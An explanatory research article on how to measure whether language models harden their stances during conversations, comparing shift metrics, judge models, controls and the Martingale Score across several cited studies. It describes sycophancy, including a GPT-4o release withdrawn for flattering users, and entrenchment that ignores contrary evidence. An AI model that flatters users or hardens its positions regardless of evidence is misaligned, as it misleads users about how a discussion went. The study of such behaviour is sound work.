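# Why language models harden their positions in conversation, and what reward design does about it

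## What does it mean for a model to entrench its position, and how is it tested?

A large language model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. On a contested question, it usually leans to one side. *Entrenchment* is a systematic tendency for that lean to grow during a conversation, regardless of the evidence the other party presents. This matters because people use these models to think through political, moral and personal questions. If a model becomes more certain in every discussion, users can't judge from its certainty how the discussion went.

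Suppose a user asks a model whether a city should make its buses free. The model answers that on balance it should, and puts its position at about 60 on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). The user objects that free fares mostly attract people who used to walk, and the model grants the point but replies that walkers benefit too. The user brings up the lost fare income, and the model answers that ticket machines and inspectors also cost money. After four more exchanges like these, the user asks for the number again and the model says 80, even though every argument the user made was against free buses.

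A model's *stance* is the position it expresses on a question, scored on a scale. Each message from either side is a *turn*. By the last turn, the model's *context window*, the text that can influence its next reply, contains the user's objections and the model's answers to them. Experimenters who want thousands of such conversations usually replace the user with a *simulated human*, a second language model prompted or trained to play the user. They often use a *judge model* to read a text and score its stance. Developers can also try to change how stances move, chiefly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward responses more likely.

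Many papers use "belief" to mean what a model expresses. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way and leaves aside whether models hold beliefs as people do. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model's statements and actions may both differ from whatever it represents internally. A stance of 80 therefore describes what the model writes, which is also what the user sees.

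The definition of entrenchment above follows He and colleagues, and its most important word is "systematic". The bus conversation alone doesn't show entrenchment, since the model may have had the better arguments. A pattern across many questions is stronger evidence, especially if the model's starting stance predicts the direction in which it moves.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments measure a model's stance before and after a discussion. Geng and colleagues write the comparison as p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c). The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x with nothing else in its context window, and the right side is the probability of the same answer when the context also contains a conversation c.

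A test of entrenchment needs questions on which people disagree and on which the model does not start at the end of the scale. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used 20 controversial social and policy topics, with reasons for and against from the website ProCon.org. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, used a single topic, the cause of climate change. Before any discussion, and with no assigned side, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated its support for human causation at an average of 5.91 on a scale that ends at 6. It had almost no room to harden, so its small movements afterwards are weak evidence about entrenchment.

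The experimenter then asks for the initial stance in a fresh context, preferably several times, because model outputs are partly random and one answer may be a fluke. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, drew ten answers per condition and kept the most frequent. Another simple precaution is to reverse the question. Siahkamari and colleagues ran half of their debates on the opposite claim, that natural processes are the primary cause, and flipped the scores afterwards. Any bias toward agreeing with the stated claim then tends to cancel out in the average.

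The discussion then ran for up to ten rounds in Geng and colleagues' study and twenty in Siahkamari and colleagues', with one message from each side per round. In both studies the other party was a model with a case to argue. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead built its simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. Models imitate people imperfectly, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) documents that prompted assistants sometimes slip back into the assistant's role. But simulation lets an experimenter repeat a conversation hundreds of times and change one thing, such as the side the user takes.

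After the conversation, the experimenter asks the original question again, with the conversation in the model's context. Many studies do this after every round, and using a separate call to the model can keep the question and its answer out of the discussion. The conclusion can depend on whether the experimenter averages the signed changes in the model's answers or only their sizes.

Without a control, a rise from 60 to 80 is still hard to attribute to the discussion. The stance might have changed because of random sampling, because a long context of any kind changes answers, or because the model was asked the same question twice. The simplest control is to ask the question twice with no discussion in between. A stricter one is to have a conversation of similar length about something else between the two questions. Studies of human opinion use both kinds. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026),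 which tested how spoken conversations with a model shift people's views on feminism, the control group recorded a short statement of their views and didn't talk to a model. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked to the model about travel.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) tested models by asking them to write a message, such as an email rehiring someone, that contradicted the position built up earlier in the conversation. When that history was consistent, Claude complied in only 2 of 15 runs. The resistance came from the conversation rather than from disapproval of such emails, because with no history the five models in the baseline wrote the rehiring email in 55 of 55 runs and an announcement in the opposite direction in 75 of 75.

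Ko and Geiping added a different kind of baseline, in which two copies of the same model discussed a topic without assigned sides. Each model settled at its own level, Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, rather than drifting to ever more extreme positions. Because the copies still talk to each other, comparison with this baseline separates the effect of assigned sides from the effect of discussion.

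### Three ways to read a stance

To get a *self-report*, researchers ask the model directly for a number or a choice, which is easy to repeat after every turn. But filling in a questionnaire and arguing a case are different tasks, and a model's performance on one may not match its performance on the other. Siahkamari and colleagues therefore also kept a tally based on the dialogue itself. The model marked each of its counterpart's arguments as accepted, rejected or ignored, which moved the tally one point towards the counterpart, one point away, or not at all. The tally and self-report agreed exactly only about a third of the time, and on average they differed by roughly one and a half points on the seven-point scale. Some of that gap probably comes from the way the tally adds up, because a model that rejects three arguments in a row moves up to three points even if its overall position has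 not changed.

Geng and colleagues avoid this objection by comparing a model's stated choices with its actions. They set tasks in which choosing a tool implied a stance, such as picking a vegan restaurant. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated choice in 72.7 per cent of cases but its action in only 43.3 per cent.

A *judge model* scores the model's free-text responses, which are closer to what users see. He et al. had GPT-4o score passages from 0 to 1, and its scores correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, though each evaluator covered 20 problems or fewer. Human ratings are themselves an imperfect standard. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three annotators who rated the same 200 responses differed from one another about as much as the judge models did.

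High overall agreement between judges can also hide disagreements that change a result. The two judges in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave the same label to 93.9 per cent of answers, yet one result for Grok changed sign depending on the judge, because it rested on one-word answers that the judges scored differently. Refusals need their own category, as in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), or a model that declines to answer may be counted as neutral. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) recommends combining judges. Averaging three different models reduced the deviation by 35 to 37 per cent.

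A judge can distort the measurement of entrenchment if it mistakes a firmer tone or a longer answer for a stronger position, because tone and length are likely to change over a conversation. Subtracting the initial stance score from the final one removes a constant error, such as scoring every answer five points too high.

Researchers can measure a model's stance from its *answer probabilities* instead of its written answer. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of one), it computes a score for every possible next token. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) asks for a digit from 1 to 7 and takes the scores z₁ to z₇ of those digits. The standard formula p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j) converts the scores to probabilities, and the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities gives a finely graded stance. This average can drift from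 4.1 to 4.4 while the model's most likely answer stays at 4.

The method fails if the answer options share a first token. Qi and Lerman used a verbal scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and both ends begin with the same word. Many commercial models also do not expose their probabilities, so experimenters have to estimate them from repeated answers. The probabilities do not always match the model's stated confidence, either. Qi and Lerman measure the mismatch as C − (1 − H), where C is the stated confidence and H is the spread of the answer probabilities, scaled from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (evenly spread). They found a substantial mismatch in Qwen3.5-9B and little in Llama-3.3-70B.

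Different ways of measuring a model's position can give different results, and none is clearly the correct one. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models to judge government actions that restrict a right, once by answering with a digit and once by writing a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then scored. On 20 scenarios that four people also rated, no model differed significantly from the human ratings when answering with a digit, but nine of eleven did when writing a paragraph. An experiment must at least use the same measure before and after the conversation, and a shift that appears on two measures deserves more trust than a shift on one.

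### Entrenchment, sycophancy and consistency

*Sycophancy* means moving towards the user's view because the user holds it. If the user already agrees with the model, a sycophantic model and an entrenching one both end up further out on the side where they began, so telling them apart requires a user who disagrees. A model is *consistent* in the ordinary sense if it keeps its position without hardening it, for example by answering 60 both before and after the discussion, although it may have ignored good evidence along the way.

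| Pattern | User argues against the model's side | User argues for the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Stance hardens | Stance hardens |
| Sycophancy | Stance softens or flips | Stance hardens |
| Consistency | No change | No change |
| Response to evidence | Softens if the arguments are good | Hardens if the arguments are good |

Sycophancy and a proper response to evidence can look the same when the user's arguments are good, so an experiment must also vary how good they are. Qi and Lerman did this for twelve health claims. They attached each counterclaim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and to one of four grades of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. All four models barely moved on clearly false claims. On overstated or absolute claims, they moved towards the counterclaim. Movement away from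 it, which Qi and Lerman call backfire, did not appear consistently anywhere. However, they tested a single challenge, and entrenchment might need more turns to build up.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines 22 open-weight models and finds that a model's earlier answer steers its next one just by being in the context, even when nothing asks the model to stay consistent. The effect does not always favour the earlier answer. In one Qwen model, a push along the internal direction that encodes the first answer moved the second answer the opposite way on 96 per cent of questions. This complicates tests of entrenchment, because an initial rating left in the conversation influences the final one.

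### Where the initial stance comes from

A model already leans toward some positions before a conversation starts, partly because of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. That training usually has two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics at successive points in training, and used GPT-4o to classify the responses as supporting, neutral or opposing.

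Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the shift in the models' opinions, and the shift came early in training. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the examples also changed the opinions the model expressed.

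Preference training on two popular datasets had a much smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which is accurate for most of their figures but understates some, such as the 0.27 rise in support on climate change under one method. They attribute the weak effect to the data, because the better and worse responses in a pair usually take the same side. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs whose responses took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, then raised support on immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred answer.

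Proximal policy optimisation, which is reinforcement learning in the strict sense, hardly moved the stance even on these pairs, because its objective penalises departure from the fine-tuned model. Training maximises r(x, y) − β · D, where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, D measures how far the model has departed from its fine-tuned version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large β, the model stays near its starting stances almost regardless of the reward. When Bhatia and colleagues lowered β, the stances moved more.

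## How do mean shift and absolute shift differ?

An experimenter who measures a model's stance before and after each conversation can average the changes in several ways, which can support opposite conclusions about the same transcripts. Suppose a model becomes firmer in favour of free buses and, by the same amount, firmer against a ban on private cars. If the experimenter scores both questions from "against" to "for" and averages the changes, the rise on buses and the fall on cars cancel out, and the model appears not to have moved even though it hardened on both questions.

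### The four measures

We can put each stance on a scale from -1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). On this scale, the rise from 60 to 80 in the bus conversation becomes +0.2 to +0.6. For question i, aᵢ is the initial stance and bᵢ is the final one, and n is the number of questions.

The *raw mean shift* is the average change, with signs kept as they stand on the scale:

(1/n) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)

A positive value means that the model moved towards "for" on average, whichever side it started on.

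The *directed mean shift* multiplies each change by the sign of the initial stance, which is +1 if the model started in favour and −1 if it started against:

(1/n) Σ sign(aᵢ) · (bᵢ − aᵢ)

A positive value means that the model moved further towards its initial side, so this measure comes closest to the definition of entrenchment. An initial stance of exactly 0 has no side, so the experimenter has to leave questions with that stance out of the average.

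The *absolute shift* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

(1/n) Σ |bᵢ − aᵢ|

The *extremity change* is the average change in distance from the midpoint:

(1/n) Σ (|bᵢ| − |aᵢ|)

In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Nasim Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) use the same distance from the midpoint to describe simulated social networks. They distinguish it from polarisation, which they define as the variance of opinions. If everyone in a network holds a stance of +0.8, the network is extreme but not polarised.

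### Five models with the same starting point

Imagine five models that all start with stances of +0.4, +0.2, -0.2 and -0.4 on four questions.

| Model | Changes on the four questions | Raw mean shift | Directed mean shift | Absolute shift | Extremity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hardens) | +0.2, +0.2, -0.2, -0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| B (retreats) | -0.2, -0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | 0 | -0.2 | 0.2 | -0.2 |
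| C (does not move) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (no pattern) | +0.2, -0.2, -0.2, +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E (drifts towards "for") | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Models A, B, D and E all have an absolute shift of 0.2, but only A entrenches its positions. The raw mean shift differs from zero only for E. The directed mean shift separates A from B, but it is zero for C, D and E. All three measures are therefore needed to tell the five models apart. A training intervention that turned model A into model B would reverse the directed mean shift without making the model's stances any steadier.

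Half the sum of the absolute and directed shifts is the average movement towards the initial side, and half their difference is the average movement away from it. For model D, both averages are 0.1.

Experimenters need some questions on which the model starts in favour and others on which it starts against. If every stance starts on the "for" side, the raw and directed mean shifts are the same number, and hardening looks identical to a general drift towards "for". This limits single-topic studies. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, started on the human-causation side of the climate question, so a further move in that direction could be either hardening or general drift.

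Papers use "mean shift" for both the raw and the directed version, so readers have to check how each study sets its signs. Siahkamari and colleagues count movement towards human causation as positive, which gives a raw mean shift. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) counts movement towards the persuader as positive. If the persuader argues against the listener's initial side, a positive value corresponds to a negative directed shift.

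### When a stance crosses the midpoint

In the table, the extremity change equals the directed mean shift for every model. The two differ when a stance crosses the midpoint. If a model goes from +0.4 to -0.6, its directed shift is -1.0 because it moved one point toward the opposite side, but its extremity rises by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. Each crossing makes the extremity change larger than the directed shift by twice the size of the final stance, or 1.2 in this example.

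A rise in extremity can therefore come from models that switched completely to the user's side and then argued it more forcefully than they had argued their own. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues avoid this confusion by separately counting "reinforcing" interactions, in which the recipient of a message already agrees with the sender's side, stays on it and becomes more extreme.

### How averages hide movement in real data

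The climate debates show how much the choice of signs can matter. In each of the 480 debates, a Discussant with no assigned position talked to an Opponent, which had instructions to argue for human causation, for natural causes or for a neutral position. On the study's scale from 0 to 6, the Opponents' raw mean shift was +0.42. That looks like a modest move towards the scientific mainstream. But the Opponents assigned to human causation fell from 5.94 to 5.16, and those assigned to natural causes rose from 2.59 to 3.89. Both groups moved away from the side they were supposed to defend. With signs set towards the assigned side, their shifts are -0.78 and -1.30, an average of -1.04. (This is not quite a directed mean shift, because some Opponents assigned to natural causes probably didn't start on that side of the midpoint.)

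Opposite movements can also cancel within a group. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite played both roles, the Opponent's absolute shift was 1.68, but its raw mean shift was only +0.07 because upward and downward movements were almost equal, at about 0.88 and 0.81 points per debate. When Luna was the Opponent and Gemini the Discussant, the Opponent's absolute shift was smaller, at 1.24, but its raw mean shift was +1.16 because nearly all the movement was upward.

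Averaging across different models also hides changes in opposite directions. Across all debates, the average distance between the two debaters' stances changed by only 0.01 points, but it shrank by 1.26 points when Luna debated itself and grew by 0.83 when a Luna Discussant faced a Gemini Opponent.

Even an average that accounts for direction can hide people whose positions harden. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with financial misconceptions from -100 to +100. Some then discussed a misconception with a model that had not been told to correct it, while others did an unrelated task. The average change in belief did not differ significantly between the groups. But 27.6 per cent of those who talked to the model moved at least five points further towards their initial belief, compared with 10.8 per cent of the others.

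### Small average leanings and strong views

Averages can mislead in the same way about where models stand before any conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. It argues that the models appear moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics offset each other. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on policing.

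But the offsetting is lopsided. Roughly half of the models' positions on single issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models also mixed liberal and conservative answers less than most voters did. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each survey answer as +1 or -1 and calculated the variance, which reaches 1 when the answers split evenly. The average was 0.60 for models, 0.61 for strong partisans and about 0.79 for the median voter. A variance of 0.60 means about four-fifths of the answers fall on one side. The models' overall lean is therefore informative, though it is a poor guide to their position on any one issue.

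The same paper's analysis of 883 political questions people had asked ChatGPT shows a clearer case of cancelling. Three judge models classified the original answers, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and new answers from five other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast. The net liberal lean, which is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones, was 6.3 points for the original answers and 7.1 for Grok's. Yet about 34 per cent of Grok's answers took a side, compared with about 19 per cent of the originals. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice, and these leanings offset each other in the net figure. The judges agreed only modestly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

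*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) includes a similar pair of models. On a scale from -2 to +2, Command R's average stance on a set of political statements was -0.38 and DeepSeek's was +0.39, both close to neutral. But the variance was 2.18 for Command R and 0.33 for DeepSeek. Together, the averages and variances give a typical (root-mean-square) distance from neutral of about 1.5 for Command R and 0.7 for DeepSeek.

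This affects how experimenters test persuasion or entrenchment. A model that is liberal overall may be conservative on the topic of a particular conversation, and using its overall lean would then give the directed shift the wrong sign. In their own experiment on persuading voters, Aldahoul and colleagues therefore measured each model's position on each topic and checked whether participants ended up on that side.

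### The noise floor

A model's answers are partly random, so two measurements of an unchanged stance usually differ. These differences can be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel in a raw mean shift, but not in an absolute shift, which counts them all as positive. The absolute shift measured when no stance has changed is the *noise floor*.

Suppose each measurement equals the true stance plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. If the true stance stays the same, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 · s. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. Putting √2 · s in place of σ gives

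√2 · s · √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

If s is 0.1, a model that never changes its stance still has an absolute shift of about 0.11. That is more than half of the 0.2 recorded for models A, B, D and E in the table. Running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of this 0.11 but doesn't reduce it. Asking for each stance several times and averaging the answers does reduce it, because the average of k independent answers has an error of s/√k. With ten answers per stance, it falls to about 0.04.

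Subtracting the floor from the measured absolute shift overcorrects. If every stance moves by 0.2 and s is 0.1, the measured absolute shift averages 0.21, because errors that make a change look smaller mostly offset those that make it look larger. Subtracting the floor of 0.11 would leave 0.10, half the true movement. The average squared change is easier to correct because it equals the average squared true change plus 2s². In this example, subtracting 2s² gives 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the square root is the true shift of 0.2.

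A control without any discussion measures the floor directly, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, 10.8 per cent of people hardened their beliefs after an unrelated task, with no conversation about the misconception. Only the excess over that rate, 16.8 percentage points, is evidence that talking to the model hardened people's beliefs.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) shows why the control has to match what the experimenter wants to measure. People debated controversial topics with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposite side. On a five-point scale, people's absolute shift was 0.87 with a standard chatbot, 0.93 with one that knew personal details about them, and 0.75 in a control group that read an opposing statement but had no conversation. Most of people's shift would therefore have occurred without a chatbot, though the 0.75 probably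 includes some persuasion from the statement as well as noise.

The model's absolute shift in that study was 1.19 in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. The model's control value is zero because no model took part in a conversation in that condition, so it can't be used to estimate the noise in the model's ratings. The direction of the movement is clearer, because with the standard chatbot the average distance between person and model fell from 3.46 to 1.71, and the model usually moved more than the person did.

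Measurement error can be systematic. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument for one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a separate copy of the model identify the stance from the text. GPT-5.4 recovered a plain "agree" only 14.7 per cent of the time. In all nine models tested, mild stances were read as strong more often than strong stances were read as mild. Part of this error arises when the model writes the argument, but a small comparison with human readers suggests that the reading also contributes. On the one proposition that nine people labelled, GPT-5.4 consistently read arguments written for "disagree" as "disagree strongly", while most of the human readers did not.

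A judge model with this tendency can distort the extremity change in either direction. It exaggerates a move from neutral to mild agreement, because it scores mild agreement as strong. It can also miss a move from mild to strong agreement, because it has already given the mild answer the highest score. Subtracting the initial score doesn't remove the error, because its size depends on the stance.

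### Starting too close to the midpoint or the end

Random error also biases the directed mean shift towards retreat. If a model's true stance is exactly 0 and the first measurement happens to be +0.1, the experimenter concludes that the model started in favour. The second measurement will average 0, which counts as a retreat of 0.1. The same happens if the first measurement is -0.1. For a model at the midpoint that never moves, the directed mean shift averages about -0.8s. The bias shrinks quickly with distance from the midpoint, to about -0.1s for a stance two standard deviations away. Experimenters can avoid it by asking for the initial stance at least twice, using one answer to decide which side the model is on and another as the starting value.

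A model that starts near either end of the scale has little room to harden. With an initial stance of +0.4, it can harden by at most 0.6 but can retreat by 1.4. GPT-6 Luna's starting average on climate change corresponds to +0.97, which leaves 0.03 for hardening and 1.97 for retreat. Even if such a model changed its stance at random, the average change would look like a retreat, since it has almost no room to move the other way. And if it became more certain, it might still give the same top rating before and after the discussion.

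Correcting the shift by dividing it by the available room makes small errors look large. A move from +0.4 to +0.7 uses half of the room for hardening, but so does a move from +0.9 to +0.95, which may be noise. It is safer to choose questions on which the model starts well away from both the midpoint and the ends.

Ross and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they asked people to discuss the misconception they held most strongly. Beliefs chosen for being extreme have more room to fall than to rise, and some look extreme only because of a chance high rating. For comparison, the same people discussed a neutral statement they strongly believed. In an experiment where the model tried to correct the misconception, belief in it fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement. After adjustment for the strength of the initial belief, the difference was 17.7 points,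 which was more than a third smaller but still statistically significant.

### What to report together

A study of entrenchment should report the raw mean shift, the directed mean shift and the absolute shift for the same conversations, and all three for a control without discussion. If it reports the extremity change, it should also give the number of stances that crossed the midpoint. It should present these results separately for each model, with the distribution of initial stances to show how much room each model had to move.

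Reporting the average change separately for questions on which the model started in favour and those on which it started against also helps. If the two groups are the same size, the raw mean shift is half the sum of the two averages, and the directed mean shift is half their difference. Publishing the initial and final stance for every conversation is best, because readers can then calculate all four measures themselves, as well as alternatives such as He and colleagues' Martingale Score, which uses the initial stance to predict the change.

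## When is a hardened position an error?

A model that ends a discussion more certain than it began may have learned something. If it leans towards supporting free buses and the user then describes a careful trial in which free buses cut car traffic, it should support them more strongly. Calling the change an error requires a standard for how beliefs should change, and He et al. take theirs from Bayesian statistics.

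A Bayesian reasoner gives a claim a probability, called the *prior*. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new probability, the *posterior*. The reasoner can't know beforehand which way the evidence will point, but can list the possible posteriors and average them, weighting each by its chance of coming about. This average always equals the prior. With b₀ for the belief before the evidence and b₁ for the belief after it,

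E[b₁ | b₀ = p] = p

for every starting belief p. Statisticians call this the *Martingale property*. The intuition is that someone who gives a claim 0.6 today, and expects to give it 0.7 tomorrow, already has a reason to give it 0.7. The size of an update may be predictable, since a large trial usually moves people more than a small one, but its direction is not.

### Growing certainty is not enough

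Suppose the reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and runs a test. The test comes out positive 75 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 12.5 per cent of the time if it is false, so the chance of a positive result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. A positive result raises the belief to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and a negative one lowers it to 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The two results are equally likely, so the average belief is still 0.6. But the belief's distance from 0.5, which was 0.1 before the test, is now either 0.4 or 0.2, so on average it has tripled to 0.3 even though the reasoner made no mistake.

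A perfectly decisive test would send the belief to 1 or 0 and raise its distance from the midpoint to 0.5. Evidence spreads a Bayesian's possible beliefs out around the prior, which can't lower their average distance from the midpoint. Conversely, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some body of evidence. So a model's final beliefs don't show an error, however extreme they are, if they average to its prior.

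This rules out extremity change and absolute shift as tests of rationality, because both are positive for a reasoner who is simply learning. The other two measures from the previous section, the raw and directed mean shifts, are better candidates because a Bayesian expects both to be zero.

A Bayesian could even harden as the model did in the bus conversation, where the user only argued against free buses. If a committed opponent's objections are weaker than expected, that is some evidence for the other side. But objections can't be weaker than expected every time, so this can't justify a model hardening in most of its conversations, whoever it talks to.

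### The Martingale Score

To turn the property into a measurement, He and colleagues collect beliefs on many questions and fit a straight line that predicts the update from the starting belief:

dᵢ = β₀ + β₁bᵢ + εᵢ

Here bᵢ is the starting belief on question i, dᵢ is the final belief minus the starting one, and εᵢ is whatever the line fails to predict. The *Martingale Score*, M, is the estimated slope:

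M = Σ (bᵢ − b̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

where b̄ and d̄ are averages over the questions. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs go with more upward updates, which is entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to fall back towards the middle. For a Bayesian the expected score is zero.

In the four-question example, the starting stances of +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4 average zero and their squares add up to 0.40. For model A, which hardens everywhere, the numerator is 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.24, so the score is +0.6. Model B, which retreats everywhere, scores −0.6, and model D, whose changes follow no pattern, scores 0. (Those stances run from −1 to +1 rather than from 0 to 1, but stretching the scale stretches starting points and updates equally, so the slope stays the same.)

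Model E also scores 0, even though all four of its stances move predictably towards "for" by 0.2, because the constant β₀ absorbs uniform drift. He and colleagues prove that the Martingale property implies a slope of zero, but model E shows that a slope of zero doesn't imply the Martingale property. The raw mean shift is still needed to detect uniform drift.

### Entrenchment in a model's own reasoning

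He and colleagues applied the score to text that models wrote while working through a question without a user. In the *chain of thought* condition, the model reasoned step by step towards an answer. In the debate condition, it argued with a copy of itself that took the opposite side.

The questions came from three domains. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events after the models' training data ended. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold and invite counterarguments. In the third domain, the models acted as an area chair at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews.

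The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each model ran under three prompt conditions: no system prompt, a "critical thinking" prompt with instructions to consider that it might be wrong, and a "prior-conforming" prompt with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. Across all domains and reasoning methods, that makes 108 setups, or 18 for each combination of domain and method. The averages below keep the signs of the published scores.

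| Domain | Method | Positive scores | Significantly positive | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Chain of thought | 18 of 18 | 15 | +0.037 |
| Forecasting | Debate | 6 of 18 | 0 | −0.010 |
| ChangeMyView | Chain of thought | 18 of 18 | 18 | +0.102 |
| ChangeMyView | Debate | 17 of 18 | 4 | +0.072 |
| Paper review | Chain of thought | 15 of 18 | 15 | +0.057 |
| Paper review | Debate | 18 of 18 | 11 | +0.143 |

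Scores were positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups and 41 of the 54 debates. Each score applies to a single step of reasoning, so even a small one can add up. If a slope of 0.10 held at every step, a gap of 0.2 between the beliefs on two questions would grow to about 0.32 after five steps.

Under chain of thought, value-laden questions scored higher than forecasting for every model and prompt. The paper's abstract describes forecasting as a domain more prone to entrenchment, but forecasting ranks last in its results. For paper review under chain of thought, the paper reports an average of 0.086, but the average is 0.057 when negative scores keep their minus signs. The reported figure matches the average with those signs dropped, which counts a tendency to retreat as entrenchment.

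The paper concludes from a regression over all setups that debate reduces entrenchment. The table supports this for forecasting, but in paper review the debate score was higher than the chain-of-thought score in 13 of 18 comparisons. The two scores also aren't strictly comparable, because one turn of a debate is a different unit from one step of reasoning.

The prompts help check the measure, because a model told to argue only for its existing belief should score higher. In forecasting with chain of thought, this instruction raised the average score from 0.031 without a prompt to 0.062. In paper review, it lowered the average from 0.086 to about zero, and two models had significantly negative scores. Perhaps the models took an extreme position in the first step and had no room left to harden, although the paper doesn't test this. The critical-thinking prompt barely changed the overall average,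 which was 0.070 without it and 0.066 with it.

He and colleagues also ran a few tests on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. On ChangeMyView with no prompt, it scored 0.070, almost the same as the later version's 0.067. The prompts differed somewhat in design, but the similarity makes sense because a model can't be sycophantic without a user to agree with.

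### What the judge model sees

The study used GPT-4o as its judge. Three other models scored some of the same reasoning, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.75 and 0.78. For DeepSeek V3, this comparison covers more than 3,800 problems, so the results don't depend on the quirks of one judge.

This check would not detect a fault that all the judges share, though, and the judge's instructions may have introduced one. The judge is told to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after each reasoning step. A "belief" in this study is therefore closer to how convincing the text is up to that point than to what the model would say if asked. The judge also sees all the steps at once. Although it is told to consider only the current and earlier steps, knowing how the reasoning ends may affect how it scores the beginning.

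That would raise the score. Suppose a belief starts at p and changes by D, the two are uncorrelated, and the judge includes a fraction λ of the later change in its first score. It then records a start of p + λD and an update of (1 − λ)D. Their covariance is λ(1 − λ) times the variance of D, which is positive for any λ between 0 and 1, so the judge would find entrenchment even in a perfectly rational reasoner. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove the problem.

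Reading the probabilities from the model avoids the need for a judge. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The model's own random answers add no information about the question, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the experimenters put five answers from separate runs into the prompt at the start, most of the drift disappeared. Real violations of the Martingale property therefore occur even without a judge, but in this setting they faded instead of building up. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for the property but doesn't prove it.

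### Does entrenchment go with worse answers?

Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so He and colleagues could compare the Martingale Score with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Across setups, larger Martingale Scores were associated with worse Brier scores. When models used chain of thought on forecasting questions, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse.

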